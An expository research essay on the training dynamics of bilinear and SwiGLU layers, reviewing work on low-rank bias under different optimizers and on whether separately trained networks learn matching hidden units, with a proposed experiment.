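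The race selects pathways rather than hidden units, since units that share a gate can still mix freely. Saxe and colleagues also don't explain how the gates are chosen, and in SwiGLU the gates depend on trained weights.

In their experiments, large initial weights, which put training in the lazy regime, removed the preference for shared representations. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same regime to explain why gated layers train faster in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They show that gating makes the optimization problem better conditioned and find that it has little effect on the gap between training and test loss. Hidden weights hardly change in this regime, so the explanation gives no reason to expect different seeds to reach the same units.

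### How far the function fixes the units

Although its training is harder to analyze, a SwiGLU layer's function contains more information about its units than a bilinear layer's does. Swish has the exact form

$$\text{swish}(z)=\frac z2+\frac z2\tanh\frac z2$$

The first term changes sign with $z$ and the second doesn't. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use this to split the output $f(x)$ of a SwiGLU layer into two parts:

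$$\frac{f(x)+f(-x)}2=\frac12\sum_h p_h(w_h\cdot x)(v_h\cdot x)$$

$$\frac{f(x)-f(-x)}2=\frac12\sum_h p_h(w_h\cdot x)(v_h\cdot x)\tanh\frac{v_h\cdot x}2$$

The first part is exactly half a bilinear layer, however large the input is. The second part adds constraints and distinguishes gate rows from value rows.

For example, a bilinear layer can compute $x_1^2+x_2^2$ with any rotated pair of squared units. In a SwiGLU layer with the same rows, the quadratic part is halved but is still the same for every rotation. The cubic part, however, is $\tfrac14(x_1^3+x_2^3)$ for the unrotated pair and $\tfrac1{4\sqrt2}(x_1^3+3x_1x_2^2)$ for the pair rotated by 45 degrees. The two layers therefore compute different functions, and a target that contains the cubic part can distinguish them.

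The distinction is weak when the gates are small. If we make the gate rows ten times shorter and the output weights ten times larger, the quadratic part doesn't change but the cubic part becomes ten times smaller. Two layers with quite different units can then have almost the same loss.

Shi and Fu provide evidence that the function a real layer computes determines its hidden units. They took individual layers from language models and estimated their weights using only the layers' inputs and outputs. For high-precision copies of six Qwen layers, using all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, the median relative error of the reconstructed function was below 0.00001. In a Llama layer restricted to 256 inputs, they recovered the gate directions of all 8,192 units. With 256 inputs, the bilinear uniqueness theorem that requires linearly independent rows would cover at most 128 units.

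If many unrelated sets of units could produce these functions, there would be no particular reason to expect a method with access only to the function to find the original set. As expected, the method recovers the units only up to their order and a scale or sign shared between each value row and its output column. This is experimental evidence, not a uniqueness theorem. For targets run at ordinary numerical precision, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and Shi and Fu never reproduced every stored weight.

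Any gated layer still leaves some freedom in the choice of hidden units. Units that share a gate row can be mixed, and if the layer has spare width, one unit can be split into two by dividing its value row between them.

Small initial weights create another difficulty. Early in training, a SwiGLU unit behaves almost the same as its mirror image, in which both $w$ and $v$ have the opposite sign, because their bilinear terms are identical. A Gaussian initialization is equally likely to produce either unit. If the target is itself a SwiGLU unit, its mirror image matches the bilinear part exactly but gives the other part the wrong sign. This error has little effect on the loss until the gates grow, by which time the unit may already be large. Two training runs with different seeds could therefore learn the same bilinear component at first and still develop different SwiGLU units.

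## Does the low-rank bias survive ordinary training?

Ordinary training usually weakens the bias towards few components. Standard initialization starts weaker components at a larger size than tiny initialization would, and Adam largely removes the growth law that would keep them small. Minibatches and moderate step sizes matter less. Pearce and colleagues trained their bilinear language models in a typical way, with GPT-2's initialization, AdamW and minibatches of 512 sequences. Most of the theorems instead assume tiny initial weights, exact gradients and gradient flow.

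### Standard initialization

GPT-2's initialization scheme draws most weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the three vectors of each hidden unit then start with a length of about 0.45 (some implementations make the output columns shorter). With vectors this long at the start, the growth law produces a smaller gap between components. If two components start at this length with constant $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the second has size 0.52 when the first reaches size 1. If both started at length 0.01, the second would have size 0.0001 at that point.

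The initial tensor isn't near zero either. Each of its 2,048 random components has a norm of about 0.09, but their sum has a norm of about 4. Even if training adds only a few strong components, the tensor keeps a high rank until something removes the random ones. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes the same problem in attention heads with standard initialization. The product of a head's query and key matrices, which determines how strongly the head connects two positions, already has full rank before training.

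Weight decay can remove the random initialization. AdamW applies it by multiplying every weight by a number slightly less than 1 at each step. With the settings that Pearce and colleagues report, this alone would shrink a unit to about 10% of its initial size over the training of their smallest language model. In their larger models, which trained for about eight times as many steps, it would leave about 0.002%. Little of the random initialization may therefore remain in those models, but this would be due to weight decay, not the implicit bias.

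### Step size

A single gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $\|p\|^2-\|w\|^2$, which gradient flow would keep constant, by

$$\eta^2\big(\|g_p\|^2-\|g_w\|^2\big)$$

where $g_p$ and $g_w$ are the gradients for the two vectors. Halving $\eta$ divides this change by four but doubles the number of steps, so the total drift halves. Moderate steps therefore keep the units approximately balanced.

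Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). In a bilinear layer, the sharpness depends on how many units the output is divided among. Suppose a layer fits its data exactly with squared error, and we replace every unit with two equal copies that each produce half its output. All the vectors shrink by a factor of $2^{1/3}$ and the sharpness falls by 21%, so the largest stable learning rate rises by 26%.

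So stability favors many small units, but the weight decay penalty is 26% larger for the split layer. This calculation compares two finished solutions, so it doesn't show that large steps would make a unit split during training.

### Minibatches and noise

The balance law holds for any $G$, including one computed from a few examples, so minibatches add no drift beyond what finite steps cause. But they make each unit's $\gamma$ fluctuate, which can change which unit outgrows the others when the units are nearly tied.

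An experiment also gives direct evidence that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses minibatches, can find low-rank solutions. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a linear network on a version of Saxe and colleagues' task of connecting input domains to output domains, using seven of each. The network had to map four numbers to four vectors, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of domains. With SGD, the shared $64\times64$ hidden layer reached a rank of about four, which is all the task needs, and the network gave correct answers for the other 35 pairs.

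Noise can keep moving the weights after the network has fitted the data. In the well-studied case of label noise, where the training targets contain random errors, theory predicts that SGD moves towards solutions where the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is small. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) predicts that Adam instead reduces the sum of their square roots. Experiments with deep matrix factorization matched this prediction, and Adam's solutions generalized worse than SGD's in those experiments.

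In a bilinear layer, splitting every unit into two equal copies lowers the sum of the diagonal entries by 21% but raises the sum of their square roots by 26%. So under label noise, we might expect SGD to spread a function over more units and Adam to concentrate it in fewer. This is only a scaling argument about exact copies in a layer that fits its data, and a language model never fits its training text exactly.

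### Adam and the growth law

Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

Sign descent breaks the balance law. Suppose a unit has one weight per vector, $p=1$, $w=2$ and $v=3$, and increasing its output lowers the loss at rate 1. Gradient flow changes the weights at rates $wv=6$, $pv=3$ and $pw=2$, so all three squared weights grow at the same rate, 12. Sign descent changes every weight at rate 1, so the squares grow at rates 2, 4 and 6. The differences between the weights stay constant under sign descent, so a unit that starts near zero still ends up nearly balanced.

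The change to the growth law is more serious. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derived growth laws for products of any number of matrices under several optimizers. They assumed balanced factors that already line up with the target. With three factors, as in a bilinear unit, sign descent replaces gradient flow's growth rate of $3\gamma s^{4/3}$ with

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=3s^{2/3}$$

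for a component that is still below its target. Smaller components now have a higher percentage growth rate than larger ones. Each vector's length grows at a constant speed, and that speed doesn't depend on $\gamma$. If two units with the same direction start with lengths 0.01 and 0.008, the second has length 0.998 when the first reaches 1. Two such duplicates would share a target component almost equally.

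Sign descent is better than gradient flow at removing components that the target lacks. Gradient flow takes 60 units of time to halve the length of such a component from 0.5 to 0.25, and 16 times as long to halve it again. Sign descent brings it to zero in finite time. This could help remove the random components of a standard initialization, provided that they cause errors on the training data.

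Adam also adds a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, to the number it divides by. Sabanayagam and Lucey show that small components grow slowly again when their gradients are well below this constant, but most gradients in ordinary training are much larger.

### Experiments with Adam

Singh compared nine optimizers on recovering a $40\times40$ matrix of rank three from too few measurements to determine it. Four of them recovered the matrix more accurately than Adam and the four other methods that rescale weights individually. These four were gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo (which rescales whole matrices) and scalar-Adam, a variant of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights. Scalar-Adam's solutions had an effective rank of 5.4 and a relative error of 0.20, compared with 14.5 and 0.57 for Adam. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's individual scales with the shared one, both rank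 and error fell steadily.

The grouping has exceptions. In larger problems, Shampoo with a fixed damping constant usually did worse than Adam, and sign descent with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

Adam and gradient descent reach different solutions even when the learning rate is small. Singh also filled in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, scalar-Adam's solutions approached those of gradient descent. The distance between Adam's solutions and those of gradient descent leveled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes.

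The difference between optimizers persists at standard initialization. In the attention heads of small transformers, the change that training made to the query–key product had an average effective rank of 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with scalar-Adam and 17.1 with Adam. The gap is smaller than in the matrix experiment, where the initial weights were tiny.

With Adam, the result also depends on the coordinates used for the initial weights. Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at initialization because their query and key matrices differed only by a shared rotation within each head. Each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error when trained with SGD, but with Adam the two models diverged at the first step and their query–key products ended 56% apart.

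Adam lacks the symmetry that makes all rotations of the hidden units equally likely in a matrix factorization, so it could in principle prefer particular units. But these experiments show only that different rotations of the initialization lead to different functions, which makes agreement between random seeds less likely.

Learning more directions can be useful. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that separate clusters of points in the plane. They proved that gradient flow turns every unit towards one axis, which gives a straight decision boundary. Sign descent also produces units along two diagonals, because its updates change both coordinates by equal amounts. The resulting boundary is bent and closer to the best possible one.

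Vasudeva and colleagues then trained networks to separate images of the digit 0, marked with a red patch, from images of 1 and 2, marked with a green patch. The test images had the colors swapped. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, and the Adam network did on 84%. They didn't measure rank, but their results are consistent with Adam learning weak features before the strongest one has removed the error.

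### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer for large models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the matrix's averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the singular values, the update is approximately $UV^\top$. ($U$ and $V$ here are not layer weights.) A direction with a tiny singular value therefore receives about as large an update as the strongest direction.

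Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) analyzed Muon without momentum in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Once the factors align with each other and the target, all their singular values grow by the same amount per step. Weak directions need less growth, so they finish growing first, the reverse of gradient descent's order. If the learning rate is too large, Muon oscillates around the solution instead of diverging. Gradient descent's balance law doesn't hold for Muon, but a similar one does after alignment, and small initializations still give balanced factors.

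Dragutinović and colleagues extended the analysis to linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Each head in their model multiplies one trained number by two trained vectors, so it has the three-factor form of a bilinear unit. Gradient flow from small initial weights learns the heads one at a time, while the simplified Muon learns them all at once. The proof assumes that each head starts along its own direction, but simulations without this assumption showed the same pattern.

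Muon need not spread one component over many units, however. Suppose that each unit of a bilinear layer already points along one component of an orthogonal target. Units on different components have orthogonal gradients, and Muon gives every component the same speed. Units on the same component have parallel gradients, and Muon preserves the ratios between those. The race between duplicates is then the same as under gradient flow. The table shows the size of a second unit when the first reaches size 1, with constant $\gamma$:

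| Two units | Gradient flow | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same component, starting lengths 0.01 and 0.008 | 0.00006 | 0.99 | 0.00006 |
| Different components, $\gamma=1$ and $0.8$, both starting at 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Muon could thus learn all the components together and still use one unit for each, but only if the units already point along the components. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the simplified Muon doesn't produce the early alignment that gradient flow does.

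In their task with seven input and output domains, the simplified Muon fitted the 14 training pairs as well as SGD did but did poorly on the other 35. Its hidden layer had an effective rank much higher than four, with many small singular values. They also trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. The training data included steps of 2 but not $-2$. The SGD model still learned to take a step of $-2$ almost as well as a step of 2, but the Muon model didn't.

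Singh's results are more favorable to Muon, which recovered exactly low-rank matrices better than gradient descent. Gradient descent did better when more than about 4% of the target's squared length lay outside its three strongest directions. Equal growth seems to do little harm when there are no weak directions to fit, but a language model's layer probably has many.

### Does the bias come from training or from the architecture?

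The same network can reach different ranks with different optimizers, so the architecture can't fully explain the low-rank bias. It might still explain much of it if most weight settings that fit the data had low rank. In that case, even weights chosen at random from those that fit the data would generalize well.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) tested this idea on matrix factorization. Its alternative to gradient descent, Guess & Check, redraws all the weights at random until they fit the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

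Guess & Check provably gets worse as the factorization gets wider. In the infinite-width limit, it predicts unseen measurements no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is because the entries of a wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting some measurements doesn't help predict the others. The theorem covers linear and other odd activation functions, such as tanh. For the linear two-layer case, earlier work proved that gradient descent from small initial weights does generalize.

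For a rank-one target, Guess & Check improves with depth until it is almost always accurate, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. This theorem assumes linear activations and normalized Gaussian weights.

Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends using rank-one $5\times5$ matrices and 15 measurements. Gradient descent generalized well with linear and tanh activations at every width and depth they tried, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLU.

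A bilinear layer is like the wide case. Each entry of its interaction tensor is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If the weights are random and the numbers of inputs and outputs are fixed, then with enough hidden units the entries, suitably scaled, are nearly independent and Gaussian, and such a tensor has a high rank. Any tendency of a single wide layer towards few components must therefore come from training, including the choice of initial scale. In a deep stack, the architecture may also contribute.

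### Does a real layer have units to spare?

A bias toward few units has little effect if all of them can help reduce the loss. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units but could reduce the loss by computing 5,000 different products. Each unit removes some of the error as it grows, but enough remains to make the others grow too. The growth law would then affect the order in which units become active and perhaps which products the layer leaves out, but there would be no reason to expect any unit to stay at zero.

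A function that a few units can represent may take many more units to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied sparse parity, where the target is the product of $k$ unknown inputs out of $D$, each equal to 1 or $-1$. A network with about $k$ tanh units can represent this target. But for training to detect which inputs matter from noisy gradients, the initial number of distinct features times the number of examples must be roughly $D^{k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors. For three inputs out of 100, this product is about 10,000. Units that are idle at the end of training may therefore have helped to find the solution.

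### Rank measurements in trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues made the best measurements in trained bilinear layers. They got output directions in three language models from sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features. For each direction, they computed the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix and tested how well the top eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation on inputs where it was active. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two.

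The result depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. For one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the reconstruction error. The layer's weights stayed the same, so these correlations partly reflect the choice of output directions.

Regularization also affects the spectra. In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues report that weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors in their digit classifiers, while adding noise to the input images increased it and made individual eigenvectors sparser. These measurements conflict with their claim that input noise lowers the rank. Since all these models used weight decay, their low-rank spectra are weak evidence for an implicit bias.

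More importantly, low rank for each output doesn't imply low tensor rank for the whole layer. Consider a layer with 512 inputs and outputs that computes

$$y_k=x_k^2\qquad\text{for }k=1,\dots,512$$

Each output's interaction matrix has rank one, so a single eigenvector describes it exactly. But the 512 outputs are linearly independent functions, so the layer needs 512 hidden units. Tensor rank is low only if the outputs can all be built from the same small set of components.

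Conversely, if a layer has only $r$ active units, every output's symmetrized interaction matrix has rank at most $2r$. A high rank for even one output would therefore rule out a very small number of active units, but low ranks for all outputs don't show that the layer has few.

Counting the eigenvectors of all the outputs gives only a loose upper bound on the number of hidden units needed. Pearce and colleagues show how to rebuild the full tensor with one term for each eigenvector of each output direction. With 2,048 features and two eigenvectors per feature, this gives 4,096 terms, twice the number of hidden units in their smallest language model. Their digit classifiers have only ten outputs, so ten eigenvectors per digit would give at most 100 terms. A preference for few units could therefore have a much larger effect in the digit classifiers.

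The eigenvectors of a single output don't determine how many units compute it, either. One feature that Pearce and colleagues examined activates on negation words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and $-0.66$. A single bilinear unit with nearly perpendicular value and gate rows would produce such a pair, but so would many units whose other contributions cancel.

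## Do independent training runs arrive at matching units?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether bilinear layers from independent training runs have matching hidden units. Bilinear image classifiers trained from different seeds compute similar functions, but the existing comparisons don't cover their hidden units. In other kinds of networks, some units have close counterparts in other runs, but many don't.

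### Comparing the functions first

Two runs that learned different functions would probably have different units anyway, so it makes sense to compare the functions before the units. If two bilinear layers have the same inputs and outputs, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can do this from the weights alone. Using primes for the second layer, the inner product of the two symmetrized interaction tensors is

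$$\langle T,T'\rangle=\sum_{h,h'}(p_h\cdot p'_{h'})\,\tfrac12\big[(w_h\cdot w'_{h'})(v_h\cdot v'_{h'})+(w_h\cdot v'_{h'})(v_h\cdot w'_{h'})\big]$$

The sum runs over every pair of a unit from the first layer and a unit from the second. The second term in the brackets is there because swapping $w$ and $v$ leaves a unit unchanged. Dividing by the lengths of the two tensors gives a similarity between $-1$ and 1, which is 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

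We can try this on the two layers that both compute $y_1=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $y_2=x_1^2-x_2^2$. One uses squares, and the other uses the products $(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ and $(x_1-2x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$. The four pairs of units contribute $\tfrac83$, $-\tfrac23$, $-\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac83$ to the inner product between the layers, for a total of 4. Each layer's inner product with itself is also 4, so the similarity is 1, as it should be for layers that compute the same function. But no unit in one layer equals a unit in the other, so we need a second measurement to compare the units.

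### Pairing the units

A natural score for two units is the product of the absolute cosines between their vectors, with the better of the two ways to pair the rows:

$$|\cos(p,p')|\cdot\max\big\{|\cos(w,w')\cos(v,v')|,\ |\cos(w,v')\cos(v,w')|\big\}$$

Cosines don't depend on length, so rescaling the vectors has no effect. Taking absolute values allows for sign flips, but is slightly too permissive. Flipping two of the three signs leaves a unit unchanged, while flipping only one negates it, so a true match also requires the product of the three cosines to be positive.

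The score falls quickly because it is the product of three cosines. If all three are 0.9, the score is $0.9^3\approx0.73$, and if they are all 0.8, it is 0.51. A score of 0.73 can still reflect a fairly close match. If the three cosines are equal, every vector is within about 26 degrees of its counterpart, and even if they aren't, no vector is more than about 43 degrees away.

The next step is to pair the units one to one to maximize the total score, an assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. For the two layers above, the best pairing gives scores of 0.49 and 0.57, even though the layers compute the same function.

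Those scores would be high in a large layer, but they mean little with two inputs and two outputs, where even random vectors have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. The scores therefore need a baseline. With 512 inputs and outputs, the best of 2,048 randomly oriented units would typically score only about 0.001. But this baseline is too easy to beat, because trained weights point in some directions more than others. A stricter baseline is to shuffle the second layer's output columns, value rows and gate rows separately among its units before matching. This keeps the trained vectors but randomizes how they are combined into units.

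Units that have shrunk to almost zero still have directions, but these mostly come from the random initialization. Weighting each pair of units by component size is therefore better than counting all units equally.

### When the surrounding bases differ

Weight comparisons work only if both layers use the same coordinates for their inputs and outputs. This holds for a single layer that maps pixels to digit classes, but usually not for a layer deep inside a network. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the coordinates between the layers of such a model can be reordered, and any of their signs flipped, without changing what the model computes. Coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another, so the dot product $w\cdot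 w'$ has no useful meaning across runs.

These relabelings don't change the hidden activations, so one can run both networks on the same inputs and correlate their units' activations. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this activation matching, as opposed to weight matching, which needs no data.

The two approaches are closely related for bilinear units. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the covariance of the activations $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ and $(w'\cdot x)(v'\cdot x)$ is

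$$(w\cdot w')(v\cdot v')+(w\cdot v')(v\cdot w')$$

which is the bracket in the formula for comparing functions. On real data the correlation also depends on the inputs, so two units with different rows may look alike because the directions they read tend to vary together. Activations also leave out the output columns. Two units can be active on the same inputs and have quite different effects on the next layer.

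Matching also has to account for sign, because flipping both $w$ and $p$ leaves a bilinear or SwiGLU unit's contribution unchanged but reverses the sign of its activation. If a unit's true counterpart has the opposite sign, their correlation is close to $-1$, and choosing the largest positive correlation will miss the correct match. Sweeney demonstrated this problem on the coordinates between layers, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and a known relabeling. Matching by signed correlation recovered just under 50% of the correct pairs, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of them.

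Units in a gated layer are best compared by their activations after the gate and value are multiplied. Comparing gates alone could pair two units whose gates open on the same inputs but whose values differ. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses the activations after multiplication for SwiGLU, so that a single reordering applies to both the value rows and the gate rows.

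Matching can also miss real correspondences, so a low match rate between two finished networks may understate how much they have in common. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several runs for which the true correspondence between coordinates was known. After 1,500 steps, matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of the pairs, while matching successive checkpoints and chaining the results recovered 91.1%.

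### What the bilinear eigenvectors show

The best-known evidence that separately trained bilinear layers are consistent comes from classifiers of handwritten digits. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of several sizes and compared the eigenvectors of each digit's interaction matrix, in order of importance. The top eigenvectors of models of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and similarity was generally higher between larger models.

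In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead looked for the best match to each positive eigenvector of a model with 300 dimensions. Other models of that size had matches of around 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. A model with 30 dimensions had matches of 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors, which looked similar when drawn as images. The team translated all the eigenvectors back into pixels before comparing them, so it doesn't matter that each run learned its own embedding.

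This is good evidence that the runs learned similar functions, but it isn't evidence about their hidden units, because the eigenvectors depend only on the function. For example, we could take a trained classifier, keep the ten most important eigenvectors for each digit, which lowers accuracy by less than 1%, and build a new bilinear layer from them. The new layer would have 100 hidden units, one per eigenvector, each of which squares its input and writes to a single digit. Its retained eigenvectors would match the original's with a cosine of exactly 1. But the original's hidden units could be completely different, with value rows that differ from their gate rows and output columns that affect all ten digits.

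Even the agreement between functions may be partly due to explicit regularization, since the classifiers in the main paper were generally trained with a weight decay of 1.0 and noise added to the images.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier with 256 hidden units on house-number digits, first without the digit 9 and then with it, and took the difference between the two interaction tensors. They then compared this difference with the tensors of a model trained from another seed. The similarity fell sharply when they removed 9 from the second model's training data and recovered when they put it back. This is further evidence that independent runs learn similar things about the digit, at least at the level of the function.

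They also trained one-layer bilinear models from five seeds to find the second-highest of four numbers. They found that weight-based similarity mostly agreed with output similarity, but they didn't compare units. The models had 32 hidden units, though 16 are always enough for four quadratic outputs of four inputs. With that much spare width, there would be no reason to expect matching units even if the functions were identical.

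### Matching units in image networks

Researchers have compared individual units across runs for much longer in ordinary networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four versions of AlexNet from different seeds, each of which classified about 58.7% of the validation images correctly. They then correlated the units' activations over the whole validation set and paired the units, both one to one and by matching each unit with its best partner, which several units could share.

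In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had only about 0.3, even when several units could be matched to the same partner. The average correlation was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lower in between. Matching units by mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

Where the two pairing methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, a one-to-one pairing must give the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner. They also found groups of units that spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in several networks but used different directions within it. Matrix factorizations can differ in this way too, but the cause may not be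 the same in AlexNet, which has nonlinearities.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared independently trained residual networks up to 32 times their normal width. After the best one-to-one pairing, the agreement between units hardly changed with width, even though wider networks have more room for useful units. Two trained networks also agreed less than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths. Tests of whether training produces matching units should therefore include untrained networks as a baseline.

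Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of units matters. They applied a random rotation to a trained layer's values just before its nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. So some sets of directions work far better than others, even though different runs learn different good sets.

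Some of the disagreement comes from earlier layers. When Brown and colleagues copied and froze the first two blocks of a network and trained the rest from a new seed, the later units matched considerably better, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Some of the mismatch between corresponding layers of deep networks may therefore arise because their inputs are arranged differently, rather than because training can produce different units from the same inputs.

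### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, both of which have MLP layers with GELU activations and no gates. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

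To test whether the bases are arbitrary, Gurnee and colleagues computed a baseline. They multiplied the second model's activations by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and looked for the best correlation again. If two runs had learned the same subspaces with arbitrary directions inside them, the real neurons should correlate no better than these random mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

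In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and several neurons may share one partner, so the neurons that passed are not necessarily one-to-one matches. Still, these shares are very low for models that differ only in their seed.

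The universal neurons differ as a group from the rest. They tend to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. For example, one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Neurons with a good match in one other model usually had one in all the others.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small during training:

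| Training steps | Share with an excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons had appeared by step 100,000, and over 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Longer training therefore adds some matches, but at this rate it would not make most neurons match.

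Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas switching off all the others had little effect. The second result is hard to believe if taken literally, because it would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 95% of its MLP neurons. They mention "control" neurons in their method, so they may have switched off a smaller set for comparison. It seems safer to conclude only that universal neurons matter more than most.

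Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that matching units are unavoidable in one case. They consider a classifier for data in which each example's label sets the exponential distributions of several nonnegative hidden variables, which determine the input. Each unit of the best solution encodes exactly one variable if the network has exactly as many units as there are variables, its activations can't be negative, and it keeps them as small as possible. Different runs that reach this solution can differ only in the order and scale of their units. In simulations with ten seeds, networks with a ReLU output slowly approached this solution. Networks without the ReLU found the same variables but mixed them together.

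The theorem doesn't apply to bilinear units, whose activations can be positive or negative. But it suggests one reason ordinary neurons might match more often than bilinear ones. GELU activations never go far below zero, which makes many mixtures of neurons impossible.

### Aligning and merging SwiGLU models

Recent work on SwiGLU transformers mostly aligns models to combine them. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) matches the hidden units of two models with the Hungarian algorithm and applies the same reordering to all three weight matrices. The algorithm always returns a pairing, however poor, so a pairing alone isn't evidence that the models' units correspond.

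Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place. This shows that fine-tuning preserves existing units, but it is not evidence of whether separate runs would find them.

Sweeney compared separately pretrained models, pairing Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 and two versions of TinyLlama with each other. All of these use SwiGLU, but Sweeney compared the coordinates between layers, not the MLP units. A complete one-to-one map between coordinates predicted worse on new text than guessing each coordinate's average. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had a stable counterpart. The models in each pair differed in more than their seed, so two seeds of the same model might agree better.

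Another common test is to average the weights of two networks and measure how much the loss rises, a quantity called the loss barrier. If the units match and are in the same order, averaging should raise the loss very little.

But a low barrier can have other causes. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the barrier fell as networks became wider, even though their units matched no better. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at larger widths, which suggests that wide networks tolerate more noise.

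Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, merge two networks by reordering one network's units so that each network's activations have almost no effect through the other's weights. The merged network can then run both computations side by side, and its predictions resemble those of the two original networks combined. This worked even for merging a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing, where matching similar weights worked poorly. Two networks can therefore merge well without having learned the same features, so finding out whether their units match still requires comparing the units themselves.

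### A test for bilinear layers

A good first experiment would use a target whose units are known and unique, such as a bilinear layer with 64 inputs, 8 outputs and 16 hidden units with random weights. Its 32 value and gate rows are almost surely linearly independent, and no two output columns are parallel, so the uniqueness theorem restated by Domanov and De Lathauwer applies. The experiment would train ten layers with 128 units each, from different seeds, to reproduce the target's outputs. If a run fits the target exactly and only 16 units remain active, those units must match the target's. The experiment would mainly test whether training removes the other 112 units or leaves some as duplicates or as pieces of a split unit.

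The measurements need two controls. The first is to randomly reorder and rescale the units of a trained layer, swap some of their rows, and check that the matching procedure still gives every unit a score of 1. The second is to train on a target whose single output is the sum of 16 equal squares. With Gaussian inputs and ordinary gradient descent, every rotation of these squares is equally likely, so different seeds should learn nearly the same function, but their units should match no better than chance.

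To separate implicit bias from other causes, the main runs should use small initial weights, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Further runs could add standard initialization, AdamW and weight decay one at a time. The initial weights and the order of the training data should also vary separately, because minibatch noise might determine which of two nearly tied units grows.

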